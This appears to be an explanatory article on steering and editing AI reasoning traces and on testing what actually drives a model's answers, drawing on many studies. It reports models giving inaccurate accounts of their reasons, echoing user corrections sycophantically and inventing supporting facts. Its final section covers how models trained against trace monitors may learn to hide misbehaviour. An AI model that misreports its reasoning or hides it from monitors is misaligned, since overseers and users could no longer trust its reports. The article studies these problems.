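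## Can a user steer the reasoning itself?

Rewriting a prompt changes the reasoning only indirectly, because the model starts again from the new question. In the bakery example, the user could have acted on the reasoning itself by telling the model in advance to list its assumptions, editing the line about the leftover rolls, or stopping the model as soon as that line appeared.

Any user can type an instruction, but editing the reasoning requires software that shows the trace and accepts a changed version. Most hosted models don't allow this. To interrupt at the right moment, the user has to see at least some of the reasoning while the model is still writing.

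### Telling the model how to reason

Companies recommend instructions such as "consider several approaches", but it is hard to judge whether a model has followed them. Researchers therefore measure controllability with simple instructions that a program can check.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described more than 13,000 tasks for testing whether instructions can steer a model's reasoning. Each task combines a problem from an existing test, such as GPQA, with one instruction about the trace. The model might have to reason only in lower-case letters, avoid a keyword, or add a given word to every sentence. The paper defines controllability as the share of traces that follow the instruction.

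OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and reported scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher top score, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both figures can be right if OpenAI no longer counted that model, released in February 2025, as current.

The same models followed instructions about their final answers between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time, so they could generally understand such requests. Some wrote that they had broken the rule. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already" and then used the word four more times.

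A model can follow an instruction in almost every sentence and still get a low score. Suppose one slip fails a trace, and each sentence has a 99% chance of complying, independently of the others. A 20-sentence trace then passes about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), but a 200-sentence trace passes only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). This may help explain why OpenAI found that controllability fell when models reasoned for longer. It can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 kept repeating the forbidden word after noticing it.

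Larger open-weight models were somewhat more controllable, but further reinforcement learning lowered one small OLMo-3 model's controllability score by more than a factor of ten. This may be because the training rewards correct answers and gives no reward for following instructions about the trace. OpenAI says it doesn't yet understand the cause.

The March results may not hold for newer models. For traces of 10,000 characters, The Decoder reported scores of 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra* later quoted what appears to be OpenAI's finding that Astra is "more capable of controlling its own CoT" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The quotation doesn't include any figures, so the size of the difference is unclear.

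The models that OpenAI tested in March were much more likely to follow instructions about their answers than about their reasoning, so a user who needs a particular format from them should ask for it in the answer. The study provides weaker evidence about instructions on how to approach a problem. OpenAI acknowledges that its tasks cover a narrow set of instructions and that models control some features of their reasoning better than others, so a model that can't avoid a word for 200 sentences might still compare two methods when asked.

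### Why an obedient trace may change nothing

One task in the study was to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A model could comply in its trace by writing "the structure that carries the genes" instead, without changing the steps behind its answer.

An instruction about method can fail in the same way. Suppose the user tells the model to start with the unsold rolls, and it writes that all 60 rolls would bring in £120, that the 8 unsold ones account for £16, and that the bakery therefore takes £104. The trace now follows the requested method, but the new steps may have contributed nothing if the model could already reach £104 without writing anything. A model told to check its work can also write "60 − 8 = 52, correct" even if the check had no chance of changing the answer.

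The user can learn more from an instruction that should change the answer. "Assume the bakery sells the leftover rolls for £1 each" should raise the total from £104 to £112. If it does, the instruction has affected the result as well as the wording. "Think carefully about the leftover rolls" doesn't imply a particular total, so if the answer stays the same, the user can't tell whether the model ignored the instruction or followed it and reached the same result.

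### Putting an edited step back

A model can't tell an edited trace from one it wrote itself, and this is what makes editing possible. Suppose the user replaces the bakery model's assumption that the leftover rolls earn nothing with "The bakery sells the 8 leftover rolls for £1 each." The software deletes everything after that line and builds a new input:

*S*′ = *q* ⊕ *s*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *s*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *s*′ᵢ

Here *q* is the question, *s*₁ to *s*ᵢ₋₁ are the steps before the edit, *s*′ᵢ is the corrected step, and ⊕ again means "attach to the end". The software doesn't add the marker that closes the reasoning, so the model continues reasoning from the corrected step and should reach £112.

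Deleting the later steps matters because, if the old total of £104 stayed in the trace, the model's input would contain both the correction and a total calculated without it.

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws the reasoning trace as a graph. Users can mark a step as doubtful, remove a step and everything that follows from it, or add a new step. The software then builds a prompt from the valid steps and the new one, and asks the model to continue.

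In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) describes an interface where users comment on a faulty step instead of rewriting it. The software keeps the earlier steps, adds the comment and has the model redo the rest. Each step includes its goal, premises and result, and users can click it to see which earlier steps it relies on.

Hippo, the prototype in *Interactive Reasoning*, has DeepSeek-R1 write a full reasoning trace and GPT-4o divide it into a tree of topics. Users can edit, delete or add branches and answer questions from the system along the way. The software then puts the whole edited trace back between the markers that open and close R1's reasoning, and R1 writes a new answer. R1 doesn't redo the reasoning that follows an edit, so later steps stay in the trace unless the user changes them, even if an earlier edit has made them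 wrong.

In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model start over after a user edits its text. Their software compares the user's version with the original, bolds the changes, removes most of the text after them and hides the numbers in the text before them. Another model condenses the marked-up text into a short prompt. The first model receives this prompt with the original question and writes a new solution.

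### Four studies with four different comparisons

The experiments on these systems are hard to compare because each one measured editing against a different alternative.

| System | Who corrected the model | Alternative | Result with the system, then with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippo | 16 people, who each used both versions | A plain trace that people could also edit | Sense of control: 5.75 and 4.19 out of 7 |
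| Vis-CoT | 24 people, split between groups | A trace that people could only accept or regenerate | Correct GSM8K answers: 91.7% and 74.8% |
| Deep Interaction | Mostly a program with access to the solutions | Follow-up messages | Correct answers within one round of correction: 74.9% and 65.2% |
| Schröppel's interface | 80 people, split into two groups | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Wrong answers that feedback corrected: 36% and 60% (not significant) |

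Vis-CoT shows the largest gain, but people using the alternative couldn't contribute anything of their own. One problem asked how many legs were on a farm after the farmer sold some cows and bought some chickens. The model correctly counted 98 legs for the animals, then added 2 for the farmer. A Vis-CoT user deleted that step and got the answer 98.

The model did no further reasoning in this case, because the user already knew what was wrong. Part of the 17-point gain therefore probably comes from people's own ability to do school mathematics. Other reasons for caution are that the model was Llama 2, which is much older than today's reasoning models, and that the paper reports no significance tests for the gain. Its reference list also appears to give several wrong author names for *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

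Deep Interaction makes a fairer comparison by testing edits against follow-up messages, which can also pass on a correction. The model first answered 54.2% of 20,000 difficult science and mathematics questions correctly. One round of follow-up messages raised this to 65.2%, and one round of edits raised it to 74.9%. So messages fixed about 24% of the initially wrong answers, and edits fixed about 45%.

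However, a program made most of these corrections using reference solutions, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. In a comparison on 200 problems that the model had initially got wrong, university students got it to the right answer within four rounds on 172, and the program did so on 150. This shows that capable people can correct the model too, but not that someone who is unsure of the subject can do so.

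The advantage also depends on what the software does with the edited text. On another set of questions, the correction rate dropped by 23% when Zhou and colleagues left out the software's processing of that text, and by 18% when they left out the model that rewrites it as a prompt.

Both versions in the Hippo study let people edit the trace, so the comparison tests the effect of the tree and the system's questions, not the effect of editing. Participants considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. They rated Hippo higher than the other version for making sense of the reasoning (6.44 compared with 5.19) and for awareness of its assumptions (6.25 compared with 4.69). Satisfaction with the final answer didn't differ significantly. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the edits led to better answers.

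People rarely changed the trace on their own. Only four of the 16 typed in their own experiences or opinions with the plain version, while everyone responded to the questions Hippo asked. One participant wrote that their friend tended to "gaslight", and the new answer included advice on what to do if that happened. They could have put this in the original prompt, but the question gave them a reason to mention it. Much of Hippo's value may therefore come from getting people to supply missing facts.

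After working on the reasoning, seven participants said they read Hippo's final answer more cautiously, but seven became less cautious. One of those seven trusted the answer to match their feedback, which is reasonable to expect, but an answer can match the feedback and still be bad advice.

Schröppel's study is the clearest reason not to judge these interfaces by how useful they feel. Participants checked four mathematics solutions, two of which were wrong. People who used the new interface rated it slightly higher for ease of use (6.09 compared with 5.69 out of 7) and usefulness (5.83 compared with 5.43). Both differences were significant only on one-sided tests, which look for an effect in the predicted direction. But the interface group judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% in the group that saw ordinary reasoning.

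That difference could easily be chance, as could the difference in corrected answers. The comparison of corrected answers covers only the 13 of 37 people with the new interface and the 24 of 43 with ordinary reasoning who recognised at least one wrong solution. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the new format's benefits, because its solutions were about three times as long.

### Does an edit take hold?

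Even when the user corrects the right step, the model may not build on the correction. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested how nine open-weight reasoning models react to changes in their own traces, using 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine could solve.

The researchers cut each correct trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. Some changes were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model or a paraphrase of the trace so far. Others added random characters, text from Wikipedia, a false mathematical fact, a wrong step, or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. The model then continued from the altered trace eight times. The researchers counted the model as robust if at least five continuations reached the correct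 answer.

Most models were robust to nearly everything. Changes near the start did more harm than later ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. Examples from a model with 14 billion parameters show how it handled different changes:

- When the researchers inserted a paragraph about slavery and the American Civil War into a problem about a two-digit number, the model noted that it was irrelevant and returned to the problem.
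- When they inserted a false claim about multiplying by 9, the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation in the question.
- When they inserted the start of some reasoning about bias in machine learning, the model continued with that topic, giving an example about facial recognition, before it noticed that it had gone off track.

In the error-insertion tests described earlier, Gemma followed false steps much more often on tasks that were hard for it. So models seem to reject an altered step when they can check it against the rest of the problem, and to follow it when they are uncertain.

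Neither study tested whether correcting a wrong trace leads to the right answer, which is what a user would most like to know. von Recum and colleagues started only from correct traces, so a good result usually meant that the model had overcome the change or ignored it. The closest case is the correct step from another model, which was that putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number adds 500. The model being tested wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct", tried it with 23 to get 523, and carried on.

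This suggests that the model is likely to keep a corrected calculation, because it can confirm the result. It may not keep a fact that only the user knows. If the user edits the bakery trace to say that the leftover rolls sell for £1 each, the model may find no such price in the question and return to its old assumption. The edited line looks like one of the model's own earlier steps, so it has no special authority. In the prompt, the same fact would be part of the question. No study seems to have compared the two approaches directly, but it is probably safer to put missing facts in the prompt and use edits to correct the reasoning.

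An edit may also fail because too little of the text has changed. Zhou and colleagues found in early experiments that a model given a lightly edited trace could repeat its old mistakes in the steps after the correction, so their software hides numbers and rewrites the text. They also warn that a model may follow a user's wrong correction and find reasons to support it.

A user can help a model by pointing out where a mistake is, even if the user can't fix it. von Recum and colleagues cite work by Tyen and colleagues, who found that language models struggled to find the first error in a trace but could correct errors when told their location. Those tests used models without reasoning training. Newer reasoning models are better at finding errors, so they may benefit less from this help.

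Starting from a stronger model's reasoning also does little to make a weak model more robust. The smallest model was robust in 65.3% of cases when it continued its own altered traces, and in 67.1% when it continued altered traces from the much larger QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B was robust in 97.1% of cases when it continued the smallest model's traces.

Finally, paraphrasing a trace lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though it kept the meaning. About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt, compared with about 8% of the sentences that models wrote after a paraphrase. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter traces, while two wrote much longer ones. The researchers think the more confident style made the models less likely to check their work. Someone editing a trace should therefore correct the faulty line and keep the sentences that express doubt.

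On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after a change raised robustness by about 20 percentage points when the researchers had inserted unrelated reasoning near the start. For other kinds of change, the average gain was at most about 3 points.

### Interrupting the model

Because a model writes one token at a time, the software can stop it after any token. The software can then discard the partial trace, end the reasoning and request an answer, or add a message from the user and let the model continue.

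The surveys described earlier suggest that many programmers already interrupt coding agents mid-task. Agents stop naturally between tool calls, when the software adds the tool's result to the model's input and can add a new instruction at the same time.

Hippo also has a pause button, but the software appears to fetch R1's full trace before building the tree, so pausing gives people time to respond without interrupting R1's reasoning. In a session after the main study, a neuroscientist asked how the brain moves memories into long-term storage, then paused the tree when it mentioned a particular pattern of brain activity. The neuroscientist asked whether that pattern carried information about memories and added the reply to the tree. Partway through, the neuroscientist felt they had more or less found the answer and wanted to skip to the final response, which Hippo didn't allow.

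The system can also determine when to stop for the user's input. An early version of Hippo stopped at every step, which demanded too much attention. The later version stops only where GPT-4o finds that the user's input would help, and it skips questions too similar to earlier ones. Even so, one participant said a model that "needs to confirm with me so many times" didn't seem very good.

Zhou and colleagues write that a model should ideally pause at each stage for confirmation, but that current architectures don't support this. The main obstacle is probably choosing when to pause, since stopping the output is easy. None of the four studies compared interrupting a model with letting it finish.

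Interrupting early can save a long wait for a wrong answer, but the model may be about to correct itself. In the Python question described earlier, R1 corrected its own mistake at step 38, so interrupting at step 30 to point it out would have been unnecessary.

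## When does revising by the trace mislead, and how can a user check?

A user who interrupted R1 at step 30 would also have drawn the wrong lesson, because they would have credited their message for the right answer that followed it. Any revision can mislead this way, and the next trace often makes the mistake harder to notice.

### When the next trace agrees with the user

Here is an invented example. A user asks which of two laptops to buy, the Aster or the Birch, and pastes in their specifications. The message also mentions that a friend loves the Aster. The model recommends the Aster, and its trace gives long battery life as the reason. The user works at a desk, so they add, "Ignore battery life. I care about the screen." The new trace contains this line:

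> The user doesn't need battery life and cares about the screen. The Aster's screen is bright and sharp, so the Aster is the better choice.

If the friend's opinion tipped the first answer, as the professor's opinion did in the hint tests, the user has corrected a reason that made no difference and left the friend's opinion in the prompt. Yet it would look as if the model had stopped relying on battery life and still recommended the Aster on its merits.

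The new trace mentions the screen because the user's message does, and it would probably do so whether or not battery life had influenced the first answer. Bayes' rule shows how little the user has learned:

odds after = odds before × *P*(echo | diagnosis right) / *P*(echo | diagnosis wrong)

Here, "odds" means the odds that the user's diagnosis is right, and "echo" means a new trace that repeats the user's correction. If the model repeats the correction 95% of the time whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the user should be exactly as unsure as before.

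No study seems to have tested this whole sequence, but several have tested parts of it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often shift towards a claim in their input whether or not it is presented as the user's belief. The researchers see deference to users as one case of a broader tendency to update on whatever the context contains. If they are right, attributing a correction to someone else won't stop the model from echoing it.

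Models also repeat reasons that someone has supplied. In one experiment from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers put a "secret choice" and a reason for it into a model's context, and the model later gave that reason in its explanation. When the model had made the choice itself, its explanation fitted whatever it had chosen. The researchers note that such an explanation can justify a choice without having caused it.

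A model sometimes invents supporting details. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), a Llama model that had been given the wrong location for The Hague wrote that it had found a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska. No such village exists. After correcting for grading errors, the researchers found that Llama claimed to know the wrong answer independently in about 9% of the cases where it followed one. They describe Llama as a clear outlier, so most models do this less often.

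*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether models accept a false account of their own reasoning. Wu had 15 models choose the better of two responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 picked response B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". After Wu thanked it for preferring A, it praised A as clear and relevant and criticised B for a confusing tangent.

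That was the only failure in 100 pilot trials. In the main experiment, nine of the fifteen models accepted the false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its first reply had given no reasons for the choice. When Wu described the choice correctly but pressed the models to change it, they changed it at a median rate of 91.4%.

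A model may find it harder to reject a user's wrong explanation of why it gave an answer than a wrong claim about what it chose. The model can check its choice in the conversation, but the real cause of an answer may not be written down anywhere.

Pasting a model's reasoning back into the prompt may also worsen its performance when that reasoning is wrong. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares three ways of adding a wrong suggestion to an exercise. Performance fell by 34% on average when the suggestion came with a justification taken from a model's own earlier mistake, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two. All these justifications were wrong, so the result doesn't apply to correct reasoning. But it somewhat supports Anthropic's advice not to paste thinking back, because a user who is debugging usually has a faulty trace.

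### Asking the model what changed its answer

The user could ask the model whether the friend's opinion mattered. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how well such questions work. They asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. When the trace was unaltered, the models named an expected item, such as Einstein, more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted an instruction into the trace to avoid that item, for instance because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Afterwards, they asked the models why the item was missing.

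| Model | Still named the item | Gave the inserted reason when asked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Otherwise the models usually gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, they disclosed it even less often, between 1.0% and 17.9% of the time. R1's figures may be too low, because R1 often hadn't dropped the item and the paper is unclear about whether the researchers questioned only models that had.

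In a similar test, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026, *Did the Model Use That?*) gave 11 leading models questions that each included a user's suggested answer. The models had to end with a line stating what information they had relied on. The researchers then removed the suggestion to see whether the model still gave the same answer.

When the suggestion had made the difference, nine of the 11 models credited it only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini credited it 71% of the time, but it also credited suggestions that had made no difference 65% of the time, so a user could learn almost nothing from its statement. GPT-5.5 had the best result. It credited the suggestion in 55% of the cases where it mattered and correctly didn't in 77% of the cases where it made no difference, for an average of (55% + 77%) / 2 = 66%. Guessing would give 50%.

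The researchers also tried a more exact instruction, telling one open-weight model to name only information whose removal would change its answer, but it still scored only 51%. Training four open-weight models on the results of removal tests raised their scores to between 85% and 90%. Models can therefore learn to give useful reports about what they relied on, but users can't expect such reports from current commercial models.

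Follow-up questions may still be worth asking if the user can read the new reasoning. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), an AI monitor detected more about a model's behaviour after the model answered questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The gain was smaller when the monitor saw the reply without the reasoning. Most people using a hosted model see the reply and at best a summary of the reasoning.

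A model that readily admits a mistake isn't necessarily less likely to repeat it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes six models guessing writers' ages, learning the truth and explaining their errors. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence in independent sessions. This suggests that a model that diagnoses its errors well isn't necessarily good at guessing ages. It doesn't show that the model failed to learn from its explanations, because the independent sessions had no access to them.

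### Ten drafts and forty questions

After several revisions, the user has to decide which prompt to keep. Choosing the one with the clearest trace can mislead, because a clear trace can still lead to a wrong answer. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a method for scoring how well a model argues, lists several ways this happens. A model may give a well-structured argument but start from a false fact, misread the question, or reach the right conclusion and then select the wrong option.

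People may not notice when a model's explanation is based on a user's wrong suggestion. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), readers rated how convincing they found explanations by an older Qwen model. Their ratings showed no statistically significant drop when an explanation was based on a wrong suggestion, and only 1.5% of the explanations mentioned relying on a suggestion.

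The link between a valid trace and a right answer also depends on the kind of problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that when a model trained on generated school mathematics problems correctly answered a problem of a familiar kind, its trace was nearly always valid. The researchers warn against assuming the same for problems unlike those in training. A reader can catch some invalid traces from the text alone, such as those that use an undefined symbol, but can catch others only by comparing them with the problem.

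Testing each draft on questions with known answers is better, though small tests are noisy. Suppose a prompt gives correct answers 70% of the time and the user tries it on 40 questions. The standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 40) ≈ 0.072

or about 7 percentage points. If the user tests ten drafts that are all equally good, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard errors above 70%, or 81%. The user will seem to have gained 11 points by revising, although nothing has improved. (This treats the scores as independent. Drafts tested on the same 40 questions share some of their luck, so the spread would be somewhat smaller.)

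Now suppose that the drafts do differ, with true accuracies of 61%, 63% and so on up to 79%. They average 70%, with a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. If *r* is the correlation between the user's criterion and true accuracy, the draft that the user keeps has an expected accuracy of roughly

70 + *r* × 1.54 × 5.7

| What the user goes by | *r* | Expected accuracy of the chosen draft |
|---|---|---|
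| A quality of the trace unrelated to accuracy | 0 | 70% |
| A quality of the trace weakly related to accuracy | 0.2 | 72% |
| The score on 40 questions | 0.62 | 75% |
| True accuracy, if the user could know it | 1 | 79% |

The 0.2 is invented, since nobody seems to have measured how well people can pick prompts by reading traces. But reading would have to be a very good guide to beat even this noisy test. The winner's score would still overstate its accuracy, averaging about 84% when the true figure is about 75%. The user should therefore test the winner and the original prompt again on new questions.

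Wu found a similar illusion when software chose the responses. He trained scoring models on human preferences after randomly swapping some of the labels, then used each model to select the best of up to 64 responses. Swapping half the labels left no information in the preferences. The model trained on them still gave its chosen responses higher scores as the number of candidates grew, but those responses scored no better on a model trained on the original labels. The model with half its labels swapped had learned to give longer responses higher scores. A user without a reliable criterion could easily favour length or polish too.

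### Turning the trace into a prediction

A trace is more useful as a source of guesses to test than as proof that a revision worked. The test has four steps:

1. Write down what the trace implies will happen if some element of the prompt changes.
2. Make a second prompt in which only that element is different.
3. Run both prompts many times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers don't enter the input.
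4. Count how often each prompt leads to the original answer.

The first laptop trace implies that the model will recommend the Aster less often without battery figures. The user deletes those figures for both laptops from the original prompt and runs each version 30 times. The model recommends the Aster 24 times with the figures (80%) and 23 times without them (77%), so battery life was evidently not the main reason for the recommendation.

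The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 30 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 30) ≈ 0.11

so the 95% range for the effect is about 3 points plus or minus 21. That rules out a very large effect but not a modest one. The user then restores the battery figures and deletes the friend's opinion, and the model recommends the Aster only 9 times out of 30. The drop of 50 points is far too large to put down to chance.

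A user who ran each prompt only once would have learned almost nothing. At rates of 80% and 77%, the two runs would give different recommendations 34% of the time, and the user could easily conclude from such a difference that the battery figures were decisive.

Writing the prediction down first helps because people often misremember their earlier judgements. Wu also asked 50 people to choose between AI responses, then sometimes showed them the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of 200 trials, and many justified the choice they hadn't made. A user who reads the new answers first may likewise wrongly remember having expected them.

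Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, have automated this kind of test. One AI model looks for unexpected behaviour in another model's answers to real prompts, then runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with this function:

`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

The call `randomNum(10, 2)` picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The names `max` and `min` suggested a range that the arithmetic didn't produce, and when the researchers renamed them `a` and `b`, Gemma gave a wrong range in only 1 of 30. Similar names, such as `upper` and `lower`, also caused the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it.

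A phrase that few people would suspect can also be the cause. A model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. These experiments ran the models without reasoning, so there was no trace. But the researchers report that the causes of many behaviours in reasoning models are also hard to predict, even from a visible trace.

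### The same test in research

The user's test closely matches one definition of a faithful trace. In a position paper, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose taking the factor that a trace presents as decisive, changing it in the prompt, and checking whether the model's answer changes as the trace implies. They write this as a score:

φ = 1[the trace explains the difference between the two cases] − 1

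The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so φ is 0 for a consistent pair and −1 for an inconsistent one. The laptop trace would get −1 in most pairs of runs, because it implies a change that rarely happens.

Pres, Li and colleagues argue that problems such as deference to a user's beliefs are hard to see in single answers, which look coherent until someone compares them with answers to related prompts. They want developers to train models on such comparisons, but acknowledge that a model might pass by being too vague to contradict itself, or might lose useful flexibility. They also cite evidence that consistency training can increase deference.

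Users can check what they have learned from a trace with the kind of prediction test used to score its faithfulness. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor guesses the answer to a changed question twice, first without an explanation and then with one. If a user would have made the same prediction without the trace, they have learned nothing from it about that change.

### Costs and limits of the test

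Sixty runs are too many for someone choosing one laptop, but may be cheap for a company whose prompt will run thousands of times. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost about $1 to $2 with a leading model as the investigator, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. Small effects take many more runs to detect. A user would need about 290 runs of each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70%.

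Zhou, Sang and colleagues also use a quicker version for large effects, in which they remove the element and run the prompt four times. They count the element as influential if the original answer appears at most once, and as not influential if it appears at least three times. If it appears twice, they reach no verdict. For the battery figures, where the original answer has a true rate of 77% after removal, this rule would correctly dismiss the figures about 77% of the time, wrongly blame them 4% of the time, and give no verdict 19% of the time.

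It can be hard to change only one thing, since deleting the battery figures also shortens the prompt and may make the screen more prominent. Trying more than one replacement helps, as it did with the names in Gemma's script. Some behaviour is too unstable to explain. Karvonen and colleagues mention stories in which the main character changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits, and filter out such cases.

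Removing one element may change nothing if another has the same effect, as with repeated facts in a trace. If the friend's opinion and a glowing review would each be enough to make the model recommend the Aster, the user would have to remove both to see the answer change. The test shows whether an answer depends on an element, not whether the model used it.

It also requires an outcome the user can count. A recommendation is easy to classify, but for a cover letter the user would have to choose a property in advance, such as whether it mentions salary. Knowing what drives an answer also doesn't show that the answer is right, since the Birch might be the worse laptop.

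### When developers reward traces

A user who keeps the prompt draft that produces the nicest trace changes only their own prompt, but a developer who rewards nice traces during training teaches the model to write them for everyone.

Chua and Evans tested what such a reward might favour. They sampled ten responses to the same cued question and paired responses that reached the same answer, one describing the cue's influence and one omitting it. GPT-4o then scored each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed instructions. Excluding ties, the response that omitted the influence scored higher 63% of the time for the Gemini reasoning model and 71% for the Qwen model. In the temple-mound example, the response that deferred to the professor scored 0, while the one with an invented link to the Hohokam scored 9.

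A grader isn't told that the cue changed the answer, so an accurate mention of it can look like confusion. Choosing the shorter response had a similar effect, favouring the one that omitted the influence 69% to 82% of the time. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for the reward models that companies use. But it suggests that rewarding tidy, concise reasoning could teach a model to omit the influences that a person revising a prompt most needs to know about.

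The worry behind hiding o1's traces is that a model trained against a monitor can learn to hide unwanted behaviour instead of giving it up. Earlier work by Baker and colleagues, which Bakker and Anwar cite, supports this worry.

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders see the traces during part of recent models' training. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation that saw an early draft of OpenAI's report, says in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI found the problem with a new automated detection system. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

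OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had no substantial effect on how well people can monitor these models. Seeing the trace made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same monitorability score, but didn't repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

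Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Its main reservation is that these measurements could miss a rare effect. Suppose a model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the grader penalised it only in those. The penalised trajectories would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or 15 in a million (the review's figure is ten times too high). Because the total amount of training is enormous, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, and its overall monitorability score wouldn't change.

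Like OpenAI, Anthropic has made this mistake. The same review reports that Anthropic exposed traces to graders in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research notes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on monitoring traces.

Hiding traces from graders doesn't remove all the training pressure on the traces. OpenAI points out that a limit on length rewards a model for writing less, and that a model may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low-scoring answers. In two of its large training runs, monitorability rose, then changed little, so any such effect was small there. But *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) found that traces can become less revealing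 even when nothing in the training targets them. Newer models may also inherit less revealing traces, because OpenAI sometimes trains them on the outputs of older ones.

These studies mostly concern whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour, so they don't show how much training changes what a trace reveals about an ordinary prompt. If fewer influences appear in a new model's trace, a user can't tell from the text whether fewer things affected the answer or the trace leaves more of them out. Repeating the counterfactual test after an update avoids this problem, because the test counts answers and doesn't depend on the model's explanation of them.
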